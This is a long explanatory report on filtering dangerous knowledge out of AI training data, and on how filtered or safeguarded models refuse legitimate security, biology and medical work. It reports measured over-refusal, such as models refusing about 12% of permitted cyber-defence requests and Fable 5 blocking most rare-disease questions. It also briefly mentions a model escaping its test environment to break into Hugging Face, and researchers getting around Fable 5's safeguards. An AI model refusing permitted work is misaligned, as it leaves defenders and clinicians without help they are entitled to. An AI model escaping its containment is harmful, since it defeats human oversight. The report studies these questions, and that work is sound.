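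In both experiments, the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered ones. Chen and colleagues replaced the removed text with text from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues trained for slightly more than one pass through what remained. Web text is plentiful, so this is a fair comparison of two models a developer could build. But the results measure the effect of replacing one kind of text with another. Extra general text can raise an overall score and hide a loss in the field the filter affected.

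The models also had little expertise to lose, so these experiments can't show how filtering would affect a model that can help plan a vaccine trial. Without any filter, Anthropic's model scored 33.7% on WMDP, less than nine points above guessing. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their model reached about 50% on the biology part, and they note that it can't compete with other open models of its size.

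Multiple-choice questions are also a limited test, because professional work consists mostly of longer tasks. An infectious-disease doctor might want help comparing treatments for a patient with hepatitis B who also needs immunosuppressive drugs. A model could have learned what the virus is from textbooks without being trained on the research papers that would help the doctor decide.

### Replacing the removed text with general biology

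Developers can replace the text they remove with legitimate text from the same field. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, has since said that replacing flagged documents with extra general biology text repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He called the choice of replacement a subtle but important setting.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues used this method only for the weak filter's final phase, and the MMLU scores are consistent with O'Brien's claim. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.71 points, and the weak filter recovered 1.61 of them. But the weak filter also removed about half as many documents from the final phase as the strong filter, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from adding related text and how much from deleting less. The researchers could separate the two effects by testing a version of the weak filter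 that filled the gap with unrelated text.

Even if the method works as well as O'Brien says, it can't restore a subject that the filter removes almost entirely, because the replacements come from documents that pass the filter. If the filter rejects most papers on viral hepatitis, additional text on cell biology will keep the model's biology score up without teaching it much about treating hepatitis.

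### A second model for registered specialists

O'Brien has also proposed training two models. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then copy it. One copy would go through the usual fine-tuning and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien suggests it might cover biology up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the other copy further on everything the filter had removed, along with any other sensitive material, and only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

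A wrongly removed paper on Crohn's disease would be missing from the general model's training data, but the specialist model could still learn from it. The developer could therefore use a cautious filter and accept more false positives. The people harmed would be those who need the knowledge but haven't registered, or whose applications the developer has rejected.

The proposal depends on whether a filtered model can learn the removed material later, and the evidence is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the papers labelled as relevant to biological weapons, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The researchers presented this as a strength because an attacker would struggle to restore the knowledge, but it suggests that restoring it for doctors could also be difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering*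 (2025), a study of how to confine knowledge to part of a model, likewise cites evidence that teaching a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start.

A more recent experiment is more encouraging for the two-model proposal. *DETER* (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of PubMed text to predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model. However, a model can get better at predicting medical writing by learning its vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of specific facts. The result therefore doesn't show that the retrained model would answer a doctor's questions as well as one pretrained on the papers.

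Cost is another objection. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* argues that offering one version with advanced virology and one without would require separate training runs, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. O'Brien's version should be much cheaper because the two models share the expensive first stage.

Anthropic and AE Studio propose a method that adds a group of extra neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive field. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology neurons change. The developer can later delete those neurons from the public version and keep them in a version for a biosecurity laboratory. With four fields, a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of fields kept or deleted.

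In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group of neurons worked about as well as filtering out the text. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and measured only how well the test models predicted text. The method still needs a classifier to decide what counts as virology. If the classifier assigns a hospital's infection-control manual to the virology neurons, ordinary users lose what the model learned from it, although the developer hasn't permanently discarded that knowledge.

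O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also keep the removed documents in a database and let trusted users' models search it. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. This is promising for specialists who need to look up a fact, but the test always supplied the right abstract. A real search would sometimes miss it, and difficult clinical questions often depend on more than one paper.

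### How much science an effective filter would have to remove

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X in 2026 why the company had decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about these weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei accepted that more research could have improved the results, but expected that an effective filter would have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make models much less useful for science, and Wei was not sure that the reduction in risk would justify that loss.

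Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to filter that kind of material too, but this did not provide enough assurance. Wei preferred classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, partly because a developer can update them quickly when someone finds a way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering subjects with few legitimate uses.

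O'Brien replied that an account like this was useful but left out the details needed to judge it. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or several stages of filtering, whether it had replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones, and how much neighbouring knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge. He also asked whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He pointed out that his own team had brought WMDP scores close to guessing without a notable drop in MMLU biology scores. He agreed that simple filters would struggle to be precise.

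The published results partly support both positions. Anthropic's filter left two thirds of the model's advantage on WMDP intact and did no measurable harm, roughly as Wei said of narrow filtering. *Deep Ignorance* achieved more, at least on questions without answer options, but did so by discarding more than 34 million documents, including a lot of ordinary medical research. That supports Wei's view that an effective filter has to be broad. In O'Brien's favor, the broad filter did very little harm on the tests his team used, but Wei can object that those tests don't measure usefulness to scientists.

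Anthropic runs its models on its own computers and can screen every conversation, so it has an alternative to filtering its training data. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't, because users can switch off any screening. Losing the same medical knowledge could therefore be worth accepting in an open-weight model but pointless in a closed one.

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become less confident about the safety benefit. He worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering. Attackers can fine-tune an open model on the missing material or put it in the prompt, and he now thinks he underestimated how much a capable model could help someone who already has the information. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models improve. This brings him closer to Wei on tools, though he doesn't suggest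 that filtering damages legitimate science more than he had thought. A smaller safety benefit would still make the same damage harder to justify.

### Filtering in larger models

Larger models could answer some of these questions, but their developers publish few details. OpenAI filtered harmful content, particularly hazardous biological knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, according to a company document quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies have the resources for this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

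*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective. It suggests that success may depend on how a developer builds the filter, but says that precise comparisons are difficult because companies often don't disclose how much data they removed.

In a more recent case, mentioned in the discussion under O'Brien's 2026 post, the Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered training data to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, but the results on the company's private tests seemed weak. Security may be especially hard to filter. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defensive work, since the two are so closely connected.

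The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is a problem for specialists, because broad domains contain more legitimate work. A filter for all of virology may be more effective than one for a few dangerous techniques, but it would also remove material that vaccine researchers need.

Nobody has established how the trade-off changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. If they do, achieving the same protection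 in a much larger model would require removing more than the 8.42% of documents that *Deep Ignorance* removed, and much of the additional material would probably be chemistry and biology.

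## Removing medicine from language models and viruses from genome models

Filters for weapons-related text remove medical papers as a side effect, but some researchers have removed a whole field on purpose. Rathi and Radford took medicine out of the training data of small language models, and the developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3, left out viruses. The researchers then tested the models on the missing field and on related subjects.

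### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted to study dangerous knowledge, but they could only train models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, which would have learned too little of it to measure. They removed medicine as a substitute and treated biology as the most closely related subject that the models should keep.

The filter's definition of medicine mostly followed the topics of three sets of exam questions. It included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not psychiatry, public health, epidemiology, pregnancy or childcare. Even a filter that applied this definition perfectly would therefore have kept much of the text on midwifery while removing most of the text on immunology.

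To filter tokens, the researchers first needed sample text with every token marked as medical or not. They produced it with Gemma 2, a Google language model, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features, and they labelled tokens in three steps:

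1. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above the average).
2. A token next to a medical one also counts if it activates any medical feature at all.
3. The second step repeats until it adds no more tokens.

The second step is meant to catch whole phrases. Without it, "catheter" might count as medical but not the words "insert the" before it.

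This procedure required too much compute to run on all the training data, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security. The classifier's F1 score on educational web pages was 0.894.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens out of a document. Masking lets the model process these tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. One of their sample documents describes a hydroponic farm and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole document, whereas a token filter can drop just the few words about infection.

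Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the token labels. They count the other half as false positives. This probably overstates the loss, since the non-medical half of a surgical textbook includes many ordinary words that a model can learn elsewhere. Many of the documents that passed the filter also contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all documents had none.

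### What the models lost

The models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the largest models' answers to common health questions. Token filtering reduced correctness about tenfold according to the paper's main text, and up to twentyfold according to a caption. Document filtering reduced it less. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria, and the one trained with token masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

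Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. They then measured loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, on medical and biological papers. For the same increase in medical loss, filtering tokens raised biology loss less than filtering whole documents. This is good evidence that filtering smaller pieces of text helps protect a neighbouring subject, though not completely.

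Filtering also affected how well the models learned when to refuse. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer general ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. The model trained with document filtering refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

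In tests on models with 61 million parameters, token filtering made it considerably harder to draw the finer distinction between neurology and infectious-disease papers from a model's internal activity. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering rules out fine-grained control within the removed field. A developer who wanted a model to discuss strokes but refuse some questions about pathogens would be better off if the model had learned both subjects.

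### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford report that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine in their 1.8-billion-parameter model. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, and the slowdown is a ratio:

slowdown = *F* / *U*

- *F* is the compute that went into training the filtered model.
- *U* is the compute that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text.

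An unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute would therefore predict medical papers about as well as the filtered one. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

This does not mean that the model became 7,000 times worse at medicine. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a moderate increase in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. The relationship is roughly:

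loss = *k* / *C*ᵃ

Here *C* is compute, and *k* and *a* are constants. If *a* were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 would multiply the loss by 7,000 to the power of 0.1, or about 2.4, and cutting it by a factor of 30 would multiply the loss by about 1.4. The two kinds of filter therefore differ much less when compared by loss than by compute.

The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain, because it seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models to models smaller than those the researchers trained. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters. One seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be enough for a model of about 22 million parameters, but the smallest in the main series had 61 million.

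The test also favours token filtering. Before measuring medical loss, Rathi and Radford used their labelling procedure to remove non-medical tokens from the test papers, so the test covered much the same tokens that the filter had targeted. They acknowledge that loss favours a method that acts directly on the prediction of those tokens, so they added exam questions and written answers. Those results confirm that the models lost most of their medical knowledge, and are easier to interpret than the slowdown.

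In these experiments, the slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. If that trend continued, a large commercial model would lose even more of a filtered field, relative to its compute, than these models did. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or look it up with a search tool.

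### The effect of labelling errors

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, which kept some medical tokens and removed some non-medical ones. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective at removing medicine. Further errors made less difference because the filter was already working poorly.

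A developer with an inaccurate classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough to learn other subjects from the text that remains. But the more text they removed, the worse the models became at those subjects. Poor labels can therefore weaken a model's knowledge of biology, because catching the medical text that was missed means also removing more of the biology text that resembles it.

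The experiment probably understates the risk to particular subjects. Random errors are spread thinly over all the training text, so a model can learn a wrongly deleted fact from another page. Real classifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes. If one consistently misclassified veterinary science as human medicine, the model might have no other text from which to learn veterinary science.

Token filtering still works with rough labels. When the researchers labelled whole sentences or documents as medical and trained a token classifier on those labels, the filter was only slightly worse. A token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's output also became more accurate than the weaker one, but a document classifier did not. This could help in fields where nobody can produce detailed labels, although it hasn't been tried on security or legal text.

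### Training against medicine as well as removing it

In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi combined filtering with suppression, which adjusts a model's weights to make it worse at predicting medical text. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, up to 20% of the text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one suppression step. The suppression steps used the most medical of the removed documents, equal to 5% of the original text.

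They compared this with document filtering alone, with token filtering, and with an unlearning method that they applied to the filtered model after pretraining. The table gives results for models of about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show how much the loss on correct exam answers rose compared with a model trained on unfiltered text, so higher figures mean that more knowledge was missing. The last column shows how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model:

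| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Either kind of filtering alone raised the loss on biology about a third as much as the loss on medicine. With suppression the ratio was about a seventh, which made it the most selective method at this size. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, suppression was less selective and harmed performance on biology more than any other method.

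Token filtering looks less attractive here than in the earlier study. It removed 20% of the text, the same share as document filtering, but did more than twice as much damage to both medicine and biology. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the two methods at equal medical loss, since a document filter strict enough to do as much damage to medicine might have harmed biology even more. But a developer who switches from filtering documents to filtering tokens and still removes as much text could make the loss to biology worse.

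Glarou and Jaggi point out that a false positive can do harm twice, once when the filter removes the text and again when suppression trains the model against it. Suppose the classifier gives a very high medical score to an article about the immune systems of bats. With filtering alone, the model never trains on the article but can still learn the same facts elsewhere. If the article is also in the suppression set, the model repeatedly trains to predict it badly, which could undo some of what it learned from other articles on bats.

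The second drawback applies only to documents in the suppression set. These have the highest medical scores, so false positives should be rarer among them than among the other removed text. Nobody knows how much damage false positives do in practice, because Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the classifier's quality. They used the same classifier to select some of their test documents, which could hide its mistakes, though the exam questions and research papers came from other sources.

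One of Glarou and Jaggi's smaller experiments shows how easily suppression can damage a neighbouring subject. Training software keeps a running record of recent changes to a model's weights and uses it to decide the size and direction of the next change. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate records for ordinary training and suppression. When they used a shared record in a model of 113 million parameters, loss on biology papers rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57. Loss on general text was almost the same in both cases, and slightly lower than without any filtering, so a developer who checked only general text would have missed the damage to biology.

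The last column of the table matters to legitimate users as well as attackers. Rathi and Radford, like O'Brien, suggest that a developer could train removed material back into a model for trusted users, and they expect the effort to be reasonable. After suppression, this took about 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone, but that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of what the model used in pretraining. Medical knowledge seems to return more slowly than the ability to predict medical writing. After much longer fine-tuning on medical papers, the suppressed model was still worse at medical exam questions than the one trained with document filtering alone.

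### Which viruses Evo 2 and ESM3 leave out

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, and ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, learn from biological sequences instead of words. Evo 2 models DNA and ESM3 models proteins. Unlike the medical models, which were experiments nobody intended to use, both are working research tools. Their developers removed viral sequences from the training data before releasing the models for anyone to download.

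In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the larger version of Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from every major branch of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people. Experts had raised concerns about misuse after the previous version came out, and the developers consulted them about what to exclude.

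*The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article about governing such models, describes the excluded viruses as those that can infect human cells. The exclusion was much broader and also covered viruses of crops, livestock and insects, so a plant scientist studying a tomato virus gets a less useful model because of a risk to human health.

Evo 2 is poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses. The model can also estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, and its estimates for bacterial and human proteins correlate with laboratory measurements. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect humans. When they tried to make the model produce such proteins, the output was effectively random. How much the exclusion harmed the model's performance on these viruses depends on how much better it would have done if trained on them.

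*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) compares two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter ESM3 model trained with the same amount of compute, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Hayes and colleagues released the filtered version as ESM3-open.

To build the filter, the developers started with about 4 million proteins that a public database labels as viral and whose close matches are almost all viral too. They added proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including 147,000 that are not viral. They then searched all the training data for similar sequences and removed 10.6 million. This was a tiny share of the total. The model still trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The developers also removed 14% of the keywords that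 users can enter to describe a protein's function, because they were associated with viruses or toxins.

The table compares the two versions. The figures for mutations are correlations with laboratory measurements, and the figures for structure are accuracy scores. In both cases 1 is perfect:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, 28 sets of viral data | 0.28 | 0.17 |
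| Effects of mutations, 189 sets of other data | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filtered version predicts the effects of viral mutations no better than a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about any particular virus. It lost much less of its ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins, presumably because all proteins fold by the same physical rules, which the model could learn from other organisms.

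The filter did almost no damage to predictions about non-viral proteins, whereas the medical filters did much more damage to knowledge of biology. Viral proteins are easier to separate from other proteins than medical text is from biology text. Databases record which organism a protein came from, and Hayes and colleagues chose viral proteins with few close relatives outside viruses. Removing an article about influenza also removes its explanations of cells, genes and immunity.

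The average for non-viral proteins could still hide a loss in a few groups. Some of the 147,000 non-viral proteins on the list probably have close counterparts in harmless organisms, and a search for similar sequences would have removed those counterparts too. Hayes and colleagues do not report separate results for the counterparts.

### The cost to vaccines, diagnostics and surveillance

Researchers who track epidemics already use protein models on viruses. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two studies that applied ESM-2, an earlier model in the same series as ESM3, to the virus that causes Covid-19. One estimated how changes in the spike protein, which most Covid-19 vaccines target, affect its function. The other combined the model with data on past variants to study how those variants spread and avoid antibodies. Such work could help health agencies decide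 when a vaccine needs updating.

ESM-2 had an advantage over the filtered models because its training data included the spike protein, as *From single-sequences to evolutionary trajectories* points out. The study concludes that protein models can help scientists understand new viruses, and notes that other researchers have used them to make antibodies more effective.

The fall from 0.28 to 0.17 is the closest available measure of what such researchers lose with ESM3-open. It may overstate the practical loss, because a vaccine researcher could instead use EVMutation, which was better at this task than even the unfiltered version. EVMutation is an older statistical method that learns from the relatives of one protein at a time. Neither Hayes and colleagues nor Brixi and colleagues report testing whether the exclusions make it harder to design a vaccine or a diagnostic test, so their effect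 on that work is unknown.

There is somewhat more evidence about identifying viruses, which matters for diagnosis and surveillance. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ViroBench*, tested 66 genome models on two tasks. One was to place a virus in its biological family and the larger groups above it, and the other was to predict what kind of organism it infects. Some tests used viruses from groups that were absent from the labelled examples, and others used viruses discovered later than those examples. The table gives scores out of 100 for a few of the models and for BLAST, a standard tool that searches a database for similar sequences:

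| Method | Viruses in its pretraining data | Classification, new groups | Classification, later viruses | Host, new groups | Host, later viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.9 | 64.9 | 84.6 | 54.8 |
| GenomeOcean | Many kinds | 71.5 | 52.3 | 81.7 | 48.8 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Only those that infect bacteria | 58.5 | 51.3 | 81.3 | 45.7 |
| AIDO.DNA | None | 69.9 | 55.3 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
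| BLAST | Not applicable | 47.7 | 41.2 | 92.5 | 65.6 |

LucaVirus, which specialises in viruses, was 17 points better than Evo 2 at classifying viruses from new groups and 14 points better at classifying later viruses. A laboratory trying to identify an unfamiliar virus would have good reason to prefer it. But the exclusion can't explain the whole gap, because AIDO.DNA trained on no viruses and still classified them better than Evo 2. Ye and colleagues suggest that it learned about viruses from the remains of ancient ones in other organisms' DNA. The models also differ in size, design and other training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving viruses out.

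Evo 2 did much better at predicting hosts. It was only about 3 points behind LucaVirus on new groups, and it led by 63.0 to 50.9 on later RNA viruses, a class that includes influenza and coronaviruses. BLAST beat every model in the table at predicting hosts across all viruses, so a public health laboratory with this task would lose little from the exclusion, as long as its database contained similar viruses.

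The safety benefit is also smaller than the developers' own tests suggest. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes later tests which found that some of the ability that filtering was meant to remove could be recovered.

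## Refusals of legitimate security, medical and legal requests

Models refuse legitimate requests, in some fields very often. Professionals notice these refusals, but they rarely learn what a developer removed from a model's training data. When a model won't explain a piece of malware or discuss a poison, a filter that deleted text on those subjects is only one of several possible causes.

### A cyber defence competition

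In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations in which students asked language models for help. The competition permitted all of this work, but the models refused 291 requests (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

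The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% of those about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs.

Wording also made a difference. Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for phrases suggesting that the user had permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized":

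| Feature of the request | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vocabulary | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Sign of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Sign of authorisation, in requests with attack vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Attack vocabulary made a refusal much more likely, but it doesn't explain most refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the 11 words, and about 250 of the 291 refusals were of requests without them. Campbell and colleagues found that a numerical summary of a request's whole meaning predicted refusals far better than the listed words and phrases did. They conclude that models refuse requests whose meaning resembles that of a harmful request. Defenders can't easily avoid this resemblance, because they have to discuss attacks to stop them.

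The result for authorisation is surprising, since an honest explanation ought to help. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them. Students may also have explained themselves more often when they wanted something risky. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite requests without the signs of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. That suggests the wording itself matters, but they describe rewriting requests that a model had already refused, and some of those might have been answered on a second attempt without any rewording.

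The refusal rates are approximate because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. These included "could be used for" and "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a complete and helpful explanation of malware. The rates for malware analysis and similar tasks may therefore be too high.

Three of the researchers also labelled 200 answers by hand. They counted 35% as refusals, compared with 50% for the automatic method, and concluded that their published rates are upper limits. That doesn't necessarily hold for the overall rate, because the automatic method flagged only 12.2% of all answers, so the sample must have contained a much larger share of flagged answers than the full dataset. If half of the sample was flagged, the published agreement of 80% implies that about 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals and that the method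 missed about 5 refusals among the other 100. At these error rates, the two kinds of error almost cancel out in the full dataset, and the overall rate stays at about 12%.

All three models date from 2024, so the figures say little about what a security team would experience with a current one.

### What security teams describe in 2026

Newer accounts suggest that refusals remain a problem, although they contain few numbers. In *The safety penalty* (2026), David Bianco of Cisco Talos, a security research group, uses the title phrase to mean the time that analysts lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how an exploit works, and they have to do it by hand.

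Bianco's main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bianco, the cloud model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help with the forensic investigation. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. Bianco gives this account second-hand, without naming the model that refused or saying how long the delay lasted. Talos also has a commercial interest in how organisations equip their defenders, because its parent company sells security products.

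Bianco argues that refusals mainly burden defenders, because attackers can use an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them. This argument is weaker when a restricted model can do things that no open model can, because its safeguards then hinder attackers too.

An incident in June 2026 partly supports Bianco. Researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic maintains that the underlying model has other abilities that attackers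 can't get elsewhere.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers that check each request for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Mythos 5, a version of the same model without some of these safeguards, is available only to approved users.

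Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls these extra blocks a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is not a false-positive rate, because it includes interventions on requests that Anthropic meant to block, and the total includes sessions from users who never asked about a sensitive subject. A toxicologist could trigger a fallback in every session without changing the overall percentage much.

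In July, Anthropic published a list of the security work that the classifiers should block or allow. They should allow incident response, log analysis, defensive configuration and malware reverse engineering, which are close to the tasks that models often refused in the student competition. They should block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. Anthropic acknowledges that both are part of security professionals' daily work, but it would count blocking a penetration tester's request as correct even though the tester would call it a false positive.

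Anthropic has since relaxed some of these restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, compares the company's models on samples of real security traffic that a language model had judged to be purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It also lets users search source code, but not compiled programs, for vulnerabilities. This limits companies that want to check a supplier's software but don't have its source code.

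The biology safeguards changed more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model. Anthropic has since rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85% in its own tests. Users should now be able to ask about symptoms and laboratory results, and clinicians should get more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5. Anthropic did not publish what share of harmless biology requests the classifier blocked before or after the change.

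The current help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, also covers Fable 5.2. It tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and doesn't recommend the models for professional biology research. The classifiers check files and search results as well as the user's own words, so something in a long report can trigger a fallback even if the user's question about it is harmless. The page lists biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, and gives no figures.

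Outside tests give some idea of the rates at launch. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. As *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports, Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered them all:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
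| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test used only the first 15 questions in each subject, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Its computer security result also shows how much the type of request matters, because these were questions about concepts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another company, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in a broader set of tests, mostly for science questions.

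### Medical questions

The largest published test of Fable 5 on medical questions predates the August change. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave the model eight sets of questions and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. The table shows the four sets that used only text. For RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, an answer counts as correct if the model's first suggestion is right:

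| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5 correct, all questions | Fable 5 correct, answered questions | Opus 4.8 correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, licensing exams | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA, research papers | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 71.7% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exams | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% | 54.6% |
| RareBench, rare diseases | 99.4% | 0.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% | 27.7% |

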